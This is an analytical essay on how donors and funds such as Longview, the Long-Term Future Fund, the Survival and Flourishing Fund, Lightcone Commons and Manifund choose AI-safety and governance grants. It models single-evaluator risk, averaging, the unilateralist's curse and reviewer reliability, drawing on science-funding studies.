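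The protection this rule gives depends on how many people assess the grant. In the earlier example, a single judge would mistakenly approve a harmful project, with a true value of −1, 16% of the time. If exactly two people assess it and both must say yes, the chance falls to 2.5% when their errors are unrelated and about 6% when their errors correlate at 0.5. If five people assess it independently and any two approvals are enough, the chance is 18%, slightly worse than with one judge. The rule works best when a second person has to examine the grant that the first one favors, and less well if an enthusiast can go around the team looking for someone who agrees.

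For each recommendation, Longview writes a report for donors that includes the best case against the grant and a set of quantitative predictions. Suppose it recommended a paper on monitoring large data centers. It might predict a 60% chance that two governments ask for briefings within 18 months, and a 15% chance that a bill includes the paper's proposal within three years. Once the results are known, anyone can score the predictions, for example by squaring the gap between the probability and the result. The 60% forecast would get a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the briefings happen and 0.6² = 0.36 if they don't. Over many grants, events that Longview rated at 60% should happen about six times in ten.

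Such a forecast shows how optimistic an investigator is, which a paragraph of praise does not. But the donor is paying for the difference the grant makes. If the chance of those briefings is 60% with the grant and 45% without it, the grant adds 15 percentage points, but once the grant is made, only the 60% forecast can be checked against what happens. Berger reported that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also make and track predictions about the core outcomes of grants they approve. The later review of past grants covers how accurate such forecasts have been.

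The donor can still turn down Longview's recommendation, but few other people are in a position to question it. *Evaluation report* (Townsend 2023) assessed Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund on behalf of Giving What We Can, an organization that advises donors. It found a solid process and a surprisingly wide network. Townsend saw partial or full reasoning for six of Longview's past grants or investigations, but only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it. The evaluators had about ten researcher-days for each funder. They also disclosed a conflict of interest, since Giving What We Can had started the fund and asked Longview to run it. The report is useful evidence that Longview follows its procedure, but much weaker evidence about the grants Longview turns down.

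That public fund is now closing. Longview Philanthropy says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it will concentrate on advising major donors. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by September 30, 2026 go into a last round of grants, with a final report due later in the year. The fund favored projects whose value ordinary donors could easily understand, and it published reports on its grants, so outsiders are losing one of their better sources of information about Longview's choices.

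### The Long-Term Future Fund's scores

A fund manager explained in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* that LTFF managers score each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 means no impact. *Our grantmaking process* describes the steps at the ARM Fund, a sister fund for AI risk whose team had earlier made grants under LTFF. A principal investigator assesses the application, writes up the benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3", and if later checks on matters such as charity law find no problem.

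Managers choose whether to add a score, so the result can depend on who has time that week. The table shows two invented applications at two thresholds within the ARM Fund's range.

| Scores | Average | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application: +4, +2, +2 | 2.67 | Funded | Rejected |
| The same, with a lukewarm fourth manager: +1 | 2.25 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Second application: +3, +2, +2 | 2.33 | Rejected | Rejected |
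| The same, with an enthusiastic fourth manager: +5 | 3.00 | Funded | Funded |

At the lower threshold, the first applicant gets the money only if the lukewarm manager is busy, and the second only if the enthusiast is available. The applications and the other three managers' opinions are the same either way.

Averaging also gives a strong opponent more power than a strong supporter. If there are four scorers and the average must exceed 2.5, an application with one +5 passes only if the other three scores average more than about 1.67. An application with one −5 fails even if the other three scores are all +5, because the average is then exactly 2.5. This bias is sensible for research that could do harm, and it guards against the unilateralist's curse, but it also lets one manager who is badly mistaken about a project block it.

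The principal investigator also influences the other managers' scores, because they read that person's assessment before scoring. If the assessment misses a serious flaw, they may well miss it too, and their scores will reflect the error. A simple remedy would be for a second manager to score the application before reading the assessment. This would take more time, since the second manager would have to find out independently what the first had already learned.

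The LTFF manager hoped the scores would eventually help the fund decide whether to look for consensus or fund anything that one manager is excited about. That would require the fund to judge how good the grants turned out to be. A score of +3 doesn't predict a particular result, so it is harder to check than Longview's predictions.

LTFF does publish who was responsible for its grants. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed most of the round's 34 grants under the name of the manager who evaluated them, often with reasons and doubts. Grantees saw the text before publication and could ask to be left out. The write-ups were shorter than before because the fund was making more grants with limited staff time, and Bergal expected most future write-ups to be a single sentence.

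### Past work, referees, institutions and earlier grants

These investigators look for signs that an author is likely to do good work, because they cannot test whether a proposed strategy paper will turn out to be right. Toner said that if a person or organization was strong enough, Open Philanthropy did not want to worry much about whether it found their idea strong.

Past work shows whether someone finishes projects, reasons carefully and writes in a way that officials can use. It is much weaker evidence that a strategy researcher is right, because most of the important claims are still untested. Muehlhauser cautioned in 2021 that he and several others had spent years trying to clarify which goals to pursue, and it was not clear that the field understood this much better than before. A researcher could have an excellent publication record on a question that nobody has made much progress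 on.

Relying on past work also shuts out newcomers, and the funders try to compensate. Coefficient Giving would consider an inexperienced researcher with an especially well-defined project, preferably with expert advisers. LTFF gave $4,800 to a recent physics graduate who was new to AI strategy, citing the applicant's first-class degree and some self-study on AI. These credentials are evidence of ability, but they don't show whether someone can reason well about institutions and politics.

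Referees know things that applications leave out, such as whether the applicant did the work they took credit for, or treats colleagues badly. In the December 2021 round, an LTFF manager supported an $8,000 grant to a doctoral student in AI governance partly because experts in the field had praised the student's work. But weak applicants can often get praise too. Suppose that 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones can find an enthusiastic referee. A good reference then multiplies the odds that the applicant is strong by only 1.5, whereas failing to produce one divides the odds by 4. Investigators learn more by asking directly about possible problems and by choosing some of the referees themselves. Even then, a referee who shares the applicant's view of AI strategy will tend to mistake its flaws for good judgment.

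An established institution can offer editors, internal reviewers and contacts in government. Largely for this reason, Coefficient Giving's call preferred projects based at such an institution or working closely with one. Funders can learn less about a particular paper from the institution's name, since a think tank may be excellent on arms control and new to AI. They may also investigate less because of the name. An LTFF manager wrote of a $70,000 grant for work on biological risk and policy, "I did not evaluate this grant in great depth". The manager's reason was that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford would have been happy to pay for the researcher's time but was unable to. This was probably a reasonable way to save effort, since the fund had already supported the researcher several times, but it meant relying on the judgment of an institution whose reasons readers cannot see.

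Earlier funding is the easiest sign to misread. It can show that a grantee spent money responsibly and delivered what they promised. But outsiders who saw that a project was "funded by Open Philanthropy" couldn't tell whether senior staff had been convinced or a program officer had used the discretionary pool. One LTFF grant of $44,552 supplemented money that one of its recipients had received from Open Philanthropy, and LTFF made it largely because the EA Infrastructure Fund recommended it. A fourth donor might have counted three funders in favor without knowing how many had examined the project closely.

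Earlier funding also tends to bring more funding. Of the 37 grants up to 2020 that Muehlhauser listed as at least partly motivated by AI governance, 21 went to six organizations, and 11 were renewals or expansions. A first grant pays for the staff and publications that make the second application look strong. At Coefficient Giving, a renewal that isn't significantly larger than the last grant can also skip the initial approval stage, and the investigator then asks mainly about progress since that grant. The pattern in Muehlhauser's list could also simply reflect good first choices in a small field.

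### Where one person can settle the matter

The clearest risk of relying on a single evaluator is that good projects are dropped before anyone else reviews them. At Coefficient Giving, senior staff see a write-up only if the investigator wants to go ahead, so they review decisions to proceed far more than decisions to decline. Suppose an investigator considers 100 projects, of which 20 deserve funding, and misjudges a fifth of the good projects and a fifth of the weak ones. The investigator puts forward 16 good projects and 16 weak ones. If senior staff approve all the good ones and catch half of the weak ones, they prevent eight bad grants, but they can't fund the four good projects that the investigator passed over because they never hear of them.

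When a project does go forward, the approvers rely mostly on the investigator's account of it. Toner mentioned that a colleague was sometimes assigned to question the case intensively, though that colleague's approval was not required. Such questioning can expose a weak argument, but it is less likely to uncover facts the investigator never looked for. The investigator often stays in charge after the grant is made, and commonly contacts the grantee every six months or so. What Open Philanthropy learns this way plays "a central part" in its thinking about renewal. An investigator who argued for a grant has a reason to judge its progress generously.

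Managers' tastes also affect decisions. An LTFF manager explained a grant of almost $100,000 for surveys on AI governance by saying that some of the surveys interested her, especially one of economists, and that she liked the idea of a specialist who could run surveys for others. These are good reasons, but another competent manager might easily have preferred to fund legal research.

A donor's preferences can also decide what gets funded. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, and that his team recommended such work to other donors instead. A commenter replied that other donors turned down most of what the team sent them, so Good Ventures' preference still had a large effect. Muehlhauser answered that the shortage was of strong projects, not money. The two explanations are hard to separate, because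 people may not start projects they expect the largest donor to refuse.

Coefficient Giving has more explicit rules for personal conflicts of interest than for other parts of the problem. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators list relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer, take the investigator off the case, or have the investigator tell the approvers about the conflict. The policy also generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, which Karnofsky did at OpenAI.

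According to the policy, investigators often have close ties to the grantees and other funders in their area. The choice of remedy depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, and in a specialty as small as AI strategy, there may be few people who know the subject but not the applicant. Disclosure rules also work better for personal relationships than for shared opinions. An investigator must report that an applicant was once their mentor, but not that they both got the same view of AI from the same books.

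### The case for trusting the investigator

Toner's main argument for this arrangement, much like Karnofsky's for champions, was that a specialist can back good work that a larger group would struggle to understand. The argument is persuasive for things investigators can learn, such as who does careful work, which official needs an answer and what other teams are already doing. It is less persuasive for whether a policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe, a question on which Muehlhauser found that equally experienced veterans disagreed. Open Philanthropy responded by supporting people who disagreed with it and with one another. Berger and Oehlsen describe this as deliberate, and mention that the top prize in an AI risk essay contest went to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking. Supporting dissenters reduces the danger of backing only one school of thought, although the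 funder's staff still choose which dissenters to support.

The second argument is speed. Longview Philanthropy (2025) said in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that its grantmakers could act on urgent opportunities within days, which can matter when a legislature is about to vote. The argument is weaker for ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving usually takes one to three months to investigate a grant and one or two weeks to approve it, so another reader need not add much delay.

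Qualified staff are the scarcer resource. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding in that area. In *New roles on my team*, the head of that program estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in a year and could easily double this with more people, and said the AI governance team was also badly short of capacity. If fully investigating every grant a second time halved the number of grants, it would be worthwhile only if the funder's choices were otherwise very bad. A second look at the largest grants, or at a sample of the rejected projects, would take much less staff time.

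The funders can also argue that responsibility is clearer when one person makes the case than when committee members can blame one another. LTFF put managers' names beside their grants, and a program officer who keeps recommending poor projects can lose the trust of senior staff. But naming the person responsible only helps with accountability if someone can later tell whether the decision was good. That is rarely possible in AI strategy, and an investigator who rejects the best proposal of the year is unlikely to find out.

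## How recommender panels and regrantors allocate money

At Coefficient Giving and Longview, a project needs an investigator who will argue for it and convince colleagues. Some donors use methods that don't require a majority to like a project. One is to follow several people at once and let each of them back what they like best. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose software turns its recommenders' valuations of the applications into grants. SFF calls this the *S-process*, for "simulation process", because participants can simulate how the grants would change if Tallinn followed different people. Another method is regranting, which leaves each decision largely to one person.

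### From speculation grant to final recommendation

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 rules, an application first goes to *speculators*, people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser to make quick grants on their own judgment. A *speculation grant* guarantees the applicant a place in the round. Applications to the main round were due April 22, and speculators had two more weeks to approve them. A recommender can also add an application that no speculator supported, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

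A speculation grant may be small. In 2025, the AI safety research group PIBBSS got a speculation grant of $20,000 and then a total recommendation of $1,014,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For an applicant like this, the speculation grant matters much more for getting the application to the recommenders than for the money. Since only one speculator has to approve, this step should rarely stop a good project that many of them read. But an applicant whose topic interests none of them may never get a serious reading, and the recommenders are unlikely to notice that the application is missing.

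The recommenders skim every application that passes the filter and study some of them closely. For each one they evaluate, they enter a *marginal value function*, a curve that shows how much the next dollar is worth at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes down. A think tank's first $200,000 might pay for its only researcher on AI treaties, while its fifth $200,000 might pay for events it could do without.

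The software then lets the recommenders take turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, it assigns some of one recommender's budget to the applicant to whom that recommender would most value giving another dollar, given what the applicant has already received. The first results are provisional. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, argue about them, revise their curves and see how the recommended amounts change. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

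Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money is allocated on each one's advice. He can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the S-process did not endorse. In 2023, he gave a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1 million before the round had finished, and the S-process recommended only $223,000 for the group.

His choice of whom to follow can matter as much as anything the recommenders write about a project. The 2025 round had a main track with six recommenders, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track with three each. SFF expected each of the two smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's $1.8 million. Those totals average about $4.7 million per Freedom recommender and $0.6 million per Fairness recommender. Recommenders in every track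 could fund any eligible application, so an applicant with a keen supporter in the Freedom Track was far better placed than one with an equally keen supporter in the Fairness Track.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

SFF designed the S-process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender mildly likes. It does this by having recommenders take turns allocating money.

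Suppose Ann has $200,000 to allocate and two colleagues have $100,000 each. Ann values the first dollar for a strategy paper at 10 units of benefit, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For a training program, her line starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $300,000. Her colleagues think the paper is worthless and value the first dollar for the training program at 9 units.

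If Ann were the only recommender, she would give about $114,000 to the paper and $86,000 to the training program, at which point the next dollar for either would be worth about 4.3 units to her. But her colleagues put their entire $200,000 into the training program, which makes further money there less useful. Ann therefore shifts more of her budget to the paper, which ends up with about $171,000 even though the other two recommenders would have given it nothing.

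Averaging the three recommenders' curves gives a different answer. The first dollar for the paper is then worth 3.3 units, and the first dollar for the training program is worth 8. Someone with $100,000 to spend who followed these averages would put all of it into the training program.

In 2025, SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average those of all the human recommenders. The simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year. Grants to five groups that work on AI governance came about in different ways.

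| Group | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $351,000 | $230,000 | $43,000 | $96,000 | $719,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 | $572,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
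| The Future Society | $0 | $336,000 | $0 | $0 | $336,000 |

More than half of GovAI's money came from the simulated average, and none came from the six recommenders in the main track. The Simon Institute and The Future Society each depended on a single track. Of the 88 recommendations SFF listed, 30 had money from only one of the three tracks and none from the simulated average.

Some of those 30 projects may have had more than one admirer, since a track has at least three members and several may have supported the same project. A recommender may also like a project but contribute nothing because someone keener has already funded it. Even so, the figures fit a system in which a few strong supporters are enough to get a project funded.

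Recommenders who oppose a grant can do little beyond trying to persuade the others. SFF puts an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wants to disown it publicly. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000.

This arrangement seems vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, but a limited budget offers some protection. The harmful project from the earlier example has a true value of −1, and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If six independent recommenders each supported anything they estimated to be above zero, at least one of them would back the project 65% of the time. If they had so many good options that they only supported projects they estimated at +1 or more, the chance would fall to 13%. At that higher threshold, a project with a true value of +1 would still find a backer 98% of the time.

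The 2026 round seems to have had a high bar for funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served as a recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more money than the round had. He also expects a lot of new money for philanthropy soon. If funding grows faster than the number of good projects, recommenders will reach projects further down their lists, and one recommender's mistaken enthusiasm for a project will become a greater risk.

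### Nine minutes per application

A recommender has to find a good application before championing it. In 2026, Mowshowitz and his colleagues had over 200 applications to consider, even after the speculation-grant filter, and were supposed to work 30 hours on the round. Spread evenly, that is at most nine minutes per application. The 2025 round had about 120 applications, so the same 30 hours would have allowed about 15 minutes each.

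Recommenders do not divide their time evenly among applications. SFF asked them to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50. If they skimmed for the one hour SFF suggested, they would have had 18 seconds per application. The other 29 hours would have allowed about 35 minutes for each of the 50, with no time left for meetings. The main track had six recommenders and $10 million to $20 million to distribute, so each nominal hour helped direct between $56,000 and $111,000.

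Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. Although he had evaluated many of the applicants before and had better software than in earlier years, he still felt "starved for time". He thought nobody could keep that many applications in mind at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down". Part of the trouble was that recommenders had to return to every application several times, which he found fairly unproductive.

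Recommenders who don't have time to read an application properly have to rely on what they already know about the applicant, a colleague's notes or a summary. Someone who has followed an organization for years may still judge it quite well in nine minutes, but a newcomer with an unusual argument depends on getting a recommender's attention in 18 seconds.

### The exchange over SFF's performance

A first-time recommender in the main track published a harsher account of the same round, *SFF is very suboptimal*, in July 2026. The recommender liked the basic idea of several people competing to convince the funder, because different outlooks each get their best projects funded and the donor keeps control. But the recommender complained that in practice the required work took much more than 30 hours, the software was full of bugs, and applicants waited five months from deadline to decision for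 a round that ran once a year.

Some of the criticisms concern whether the grants reflect what recommenders believe. One experienced recommender had entered curves that assigned no value to funding above $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after the critic objected. Such a cutoff affects smaller grants too. If a curve falls in a straight line to zero at $1.7 million, the next dollar after $850,000 is worth half as much as the first. If the line reaches zero at $3.4 million, that dollar is worth three quarters as much. A recommender who replied to the post thought they might be the person described and said the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticisms overall.

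The critic was even more worried about *matching pledges*, which are promises to match other people's donations up to a limit. The software raises the value of a grant made this way to reflect the outside money it may attract. According to the critic, SFF explained the details only at the end of the round, and several recommenders probably left the settings at their default values. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of SFF's recommendations in 2025.

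The post also described a loss of knowledge between rounds. SFF recruits a partly new panel each time, so nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator who recommended a grant often checks on it for years. A new panel has no earlier decision to defend, so it can correct an old mistake. But recommenders lacked information that professional grantmakers have about particular organizations, so they may repeat a mistake that somebody else has already discovered.

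Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, replied that staff had chosen the confusing short names for applications by hand, though the critic had blamed AI. Recommenders did have a tool for dividing up the work. A bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three applications, and his team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The edit log showed that the software had restored an old version of one of the critic's notes and cut off three others, all of which his team could recover.

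He also disputed the claim that applicants had to write a second application explaining why they needed money quickly. The request for a speculation grant is part of the main form, and the question about urgency is optional. Speculation grants were also SFF's answer to the complaint about speed, and speculators had approved over $8 million of them in April and May. He defended the long form by arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would compete with the careful ones for attention.

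These corrections matter for judging the software and the critic's accuracy, but they don't solve the largest problem. The reply confirms that recommenders had to skim about 200 applications, up from about 120, while their other required work stayed the same. The critic believed they had read no application in full and reported that recommenders often used AI summaries. A long form may discourage careless applicants, but it is an inefficient way to do so if few people read the answers. If six people rely on the same summary, they could also all miss whatever it leaves out.

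The critic, a participant in the process, guessed that SFF's grants achieve "probably over half" of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. The critic based this estimate partly on earlier rounds and made it before Tallinn had decided the 2026 grants. Mowshowitz found the specific criticisms valid but still viewed SFF positively overall. Their agreement about the workload is good evidence that the process was under strain, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the grants, since an exhausted panel could still choose well.

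### How Lightcone Commons changes the process

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and has long experience with SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, launched an alternative platform, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the platform, which is open to many donors and should eventually run a round every three months. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23.

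Lightcone Commons calls its recommenders evaluators, and they put projects in a *funding order*. An evaluator might give to one project until another dollar there would be only as useful as a dollar to a second project, then fund both until a third becomes equally attractive. Funders can rank projects this way themselves, or they can rank evaluators, following Alice's recommendations until her next one looks no better than Bob's first. SFF's funder has a similar choice, but Lightcone Commons lets any number of donors choose separately and bring their own evaluators.

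When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose one has $3 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the second funder pays for the remaining $50,000 alone:

first funder: $100,000 × 3/4 = $75,000

second funder: $100,000 × 1/4 + $50,000 = $75,000

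The project receives $150,000, the higher of the two limits. A third funder who would give nothing does not reduce that amount, even if they think the project is harmful, because Lightcone Commons has no veto. Habryka wants people who disagree strongly about other matters to be able to share the cost of whatever they both value. The rule also lets the most enthusiastic participant set the size of the grant.

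It also gives funders a reason to understate their interest. If the first funder pretended not to want the project, the second would still pay the full $150,000, and the first would have $75,000 more for something else. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat, but he thinks others would notice. Each funder also sees how the costs will be split before approving the final result, and can respond if somebody else changes their order. These safeguards should work against crude manipulation, but they would be less effective against a funder who really is unsure how much a project is worth and settles on a conveniently low figure.

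Deferring to an evaluator saves a funder a lot of work. Habryka suggests about 50 hours for funders who choose projects directly, 10 hours for those who need to decide which evaluators to trust, and two or three hours for those who bring their own evaluators. Many busy donors will presumably rely on an evaluator. If a donor ranks an evaluator first and that evaluator ranks a strategy paper first, the paper can get its money without anyone else reading the application.

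This is more likely than at SFF because evaluators don't have to look at every application. They can keep to subjects they know, and they don't have to attend meetings. Mowshowitz sees this freedom as the solution to the overload he experienced at SFF, and he plans to leave out projects outside his main interests by default. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, with independent errors and evaluators who support only projects they estimate at +1 or more.

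| Evaluators who study the project | Chance that a harmful project (−1) finds a backer | Chance that a good project (+1) finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 13% | 1.6% |

Having fewer readers lowers the chance that one of them will mistakenly support a harmful project, but it also makes a good project much easier to overlook. Specialists may make smaller errors than people who skim 200 applications, in which case the results would be better than these figures. The benefit will be greatest in fields that attract several specialists, but a paper on an unfashionable question in AI strategy might have one competent reader or none.

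Lightcone Commons also drops SFF's requirement for a speculation grant. Its staff instead read every application, label it by subject and give it several ratings from one to five stars. A low rating does not exclude an application, but evaluators with hundreds to read may well start with the five-star ones and never reach the rest. One commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would direct much of the money. A blind spot in the ratings could affect every evaluator, however much their opinions differ. Asking each evaluator to read a few low-rated applications chosen at random would give some idea of what the ratings miss.

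Errors could also spread because evaluators can, by default, see one another's funding orders and may copy them. The platform also encourages evaluators to comment on each other's reasoning. This debate may uncover a serious mistake, and funders who watch it can learn which evaluators argue carefully. Habryka's first recruits included people who knew SFF from the inside, among them Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Habryka himself. To the extent that the same people evaluate proposals, the new platform doesn't add new judgment.

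Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, although large funders pay less. An evaluator who directs $2 million would normally earn $40,000. If a first round takes 80 hours, at the upper end of Habryka's minimum estimates, the evaluator would earn $500 an hour. This pay could attract capable people who would not read applications for free, and it gives them a reason to explain their choices well enough to win donors' trust.

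However, the fee does not depend on what the grants achieve. An evaluator who persuades a donor to save the money for a better opportunity next year earns nothing from it this year, and one who shares a rich donor's views may earn more than a better judge who doesn't. It is hard to see how a fee could directly reward good judgment when nobody can measure results, but a flat payment for each round would at least avoid rewarding evaluators for directing more money.

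Lightcone Infrastructure had already tried a panel with Lightspeed Grants in 2023. The announcement, *launching lightspeed grants apply by july 6th*, described about five evaluators, chosen for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and references. Such networks help evaluators check applicants' claims about themselves, but also make it more likely that several evaluators will hear the same person's opinion.

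Lightspeed ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, with different recommenders but similar applicants and the same main funder. The two rounds could have been a rare test of whether two panels would make the same choices if SFF had not used Lightspeed's amounts to help set its own, so that applicants to both would not get too much money. This was sensible, but we cannot tell from the final grants how far the panels agreed. For example, Lightspeed recommended about $473,000 for FAR AI, and SFF recommended about $404,000. For Orthogonal, Lightspeed recommended $493,000 and SFF's panel recommended nothing, perhaps because the panel disliked the project or thought it already had enough money.

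### Regrantors

A panel is a slow, labor-intensive way to decide on a small grant. If six recommenders each spend 35 minutes on a request for $10,000, they spend a combined three and a half hours before they discuss it. Regranting avoids this by letting one person decide, often someone who already knows the applicant or the subject.

The FTX Future Fund made regranting prominent in 2022. The fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave budgets to people outside its small staff so they could find projects the staff would have missed. Staff screened the proposed grants, mainly for possible harm and legal problems, but did not repeat the regrantors' full assessments. The program ended when FTX collapsed that November.

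Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects, has run a regranting program since 2023. Manifund and its donors choose the regrantors, many of whom work in AI safety, and give them budgets that have ranged from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars. Regrantors can respond to proposals on the site or approach people who have not applied. Each project normally has a public page where the regrantor explains the grant and other users can comment or donate. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, suitable for a charity and not obviously seriously dangerous, but they leave the regrantor to judge whether it is a good use of money.

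Relying on a single evaluator is riskiest in regranting, because a regrantor can fund a misjudged project without a colleague agreeing to it or another recommender ranking it. The regrantor's budget limits how much the donor can lose, but not how much harm a project could do. A $20,000 grant might be enough to publish an argument that persuades a government to adopt a bad policy.

Several regrantors with separate budgets bring back the unilateralist's curse, because an applicant can go from one to the next. With ten independent regrantors who fund only projects they estimate at +1 or more, a project with a true value of −1 would find a backer about 21% of the time. Public reasoning can reduce this danger, because a regrantor who rejects a project can explain why before another funds it. But people are often reluctant to criticize an applicant in public, so a page that contains only praise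 may reflect who was willing to comment more than what regrantors think. A famous supporter's comment can also persuade others who have no evidence of their own.

SFF's speculators are also a kind of regrantor. If the panel's final recommendation is smaller than a speculation grant, SFF does not ask for the difference back. In 2025, the Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a final recommendation of $383,000. Across the round, speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations by $0.59 million.

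Lightcone Commons offers funders a similar program for "direct grantors". Habryka lets each funder decide how closely to supervise them. The funder can review each grant, have Lightcone's staff go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out immediately. He hopes that in future rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within a week or two.

Lightcone Commons refills these budgets from what the panel later allocates to the same projects. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantor and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. SFF also repays speculators through its later rounds.

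Replacing only the spending that evaluators later support protects the donor from grantors with consistently poor judgment, provided the evaluators can recognize it. It also rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like. Suppose two grantors start with $100,000 each and spend it all. Evaluators later support 90% of the first grantor's spending and 30% of the second's, so the grantors then have $90,000 and $30,000. After another round with the same results, they have $81,000 and $9,000. The second grantor's budget shrinks this quickly whether the grantor has poor judgment or found good projects that the evaluators failed to appreciate.

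Habryka encourages funders to soften this by partly repaying grantors for projects that narrowly missed a recommendation, and by giving more to those whose grants evaluators later judge to have had a large impact. The first measure does nothing for a project that every evaluator dislikes, and the second works only if evaluators can recognize impact after the fact. A donor who wants regrantors to bring in independent opinions could instead promise each of them a fixed budget for several years, whether or not the panel likes their choices. However, regrantors with bad judgment would also keep their budgets.

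## Studies of expert review in science funding

A donor who follows a recommender, or refills a regrantor's budget when evaluators approve of the grants, trusts experts to recognize good research in advance. Governments trust scientists in the same way when they fund research, and social scientists have been checking the results for more than 40 years. They have thousands of cases and, unlike funders of AI strategy research, can roughly measure how the work turned out by counting how often other scientists cite it. Science funding therefore offers the best evidence on how well experts judge proposals.

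### Would another panel choose the same projects?

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published the classic test of whether funding decisions depend on the choice of reviewers in 1981. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 unfunded in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and repeated the NSF's postal review with new reviewers. The Coles concluded that a second, equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25% to 30% of the decisions.

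Tossing coins would have reversed 50% of the decisions, because the NSF had funded half of the proposals. The actual reversal rate of 25% to 30% was therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and chance. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder backs the top half, the share of reversals is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two panels' average scores. The observed rate implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. At the same correlation, panels agree much less on which proposals to fund when money is scarce. With a correlation of 0.65 and enough money for one proposal in ten, a second panel would replace about 57% of the first panel's choices.

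One critic complained that the published report left out so many details that readers had to guess at parts of the method. Jonathan Cole wasn't surprised that reviewers disagreed, since scientists at the frontier of a field often have good reasons to differ about what is worth doing.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a more recent experiment, which found even less agreement. The researchers recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers whose applications came from the same set of 25. They found no agreement in the reviewers' scores or written critiques, so an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

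Reviewers' scores differed partly because they used the scale differently. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer consistently turned weaknesses into a score, but reviewers had little in common in how they did so. A funder that compares only the scores may therefore see disagreement where two reviewers found much the same weaknesses.

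It was also a very hard test. The NIH had eventually funded every one of these applications, some immediately and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can't rank 25 good applications might still be able to reject a bad one. But agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down.

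Discussion made NIH grant reviewers look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, because each panel had reached a different consensus. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund also revise their valuations after discussion, so their final agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If the fund kept the valuations they entered before the meeting, it could see how much of the agreement came from discussion.

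In the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) gathered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analyzed 89,284 of them. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A funder can use this to estimate how many reviewers it would need for a given reliability.

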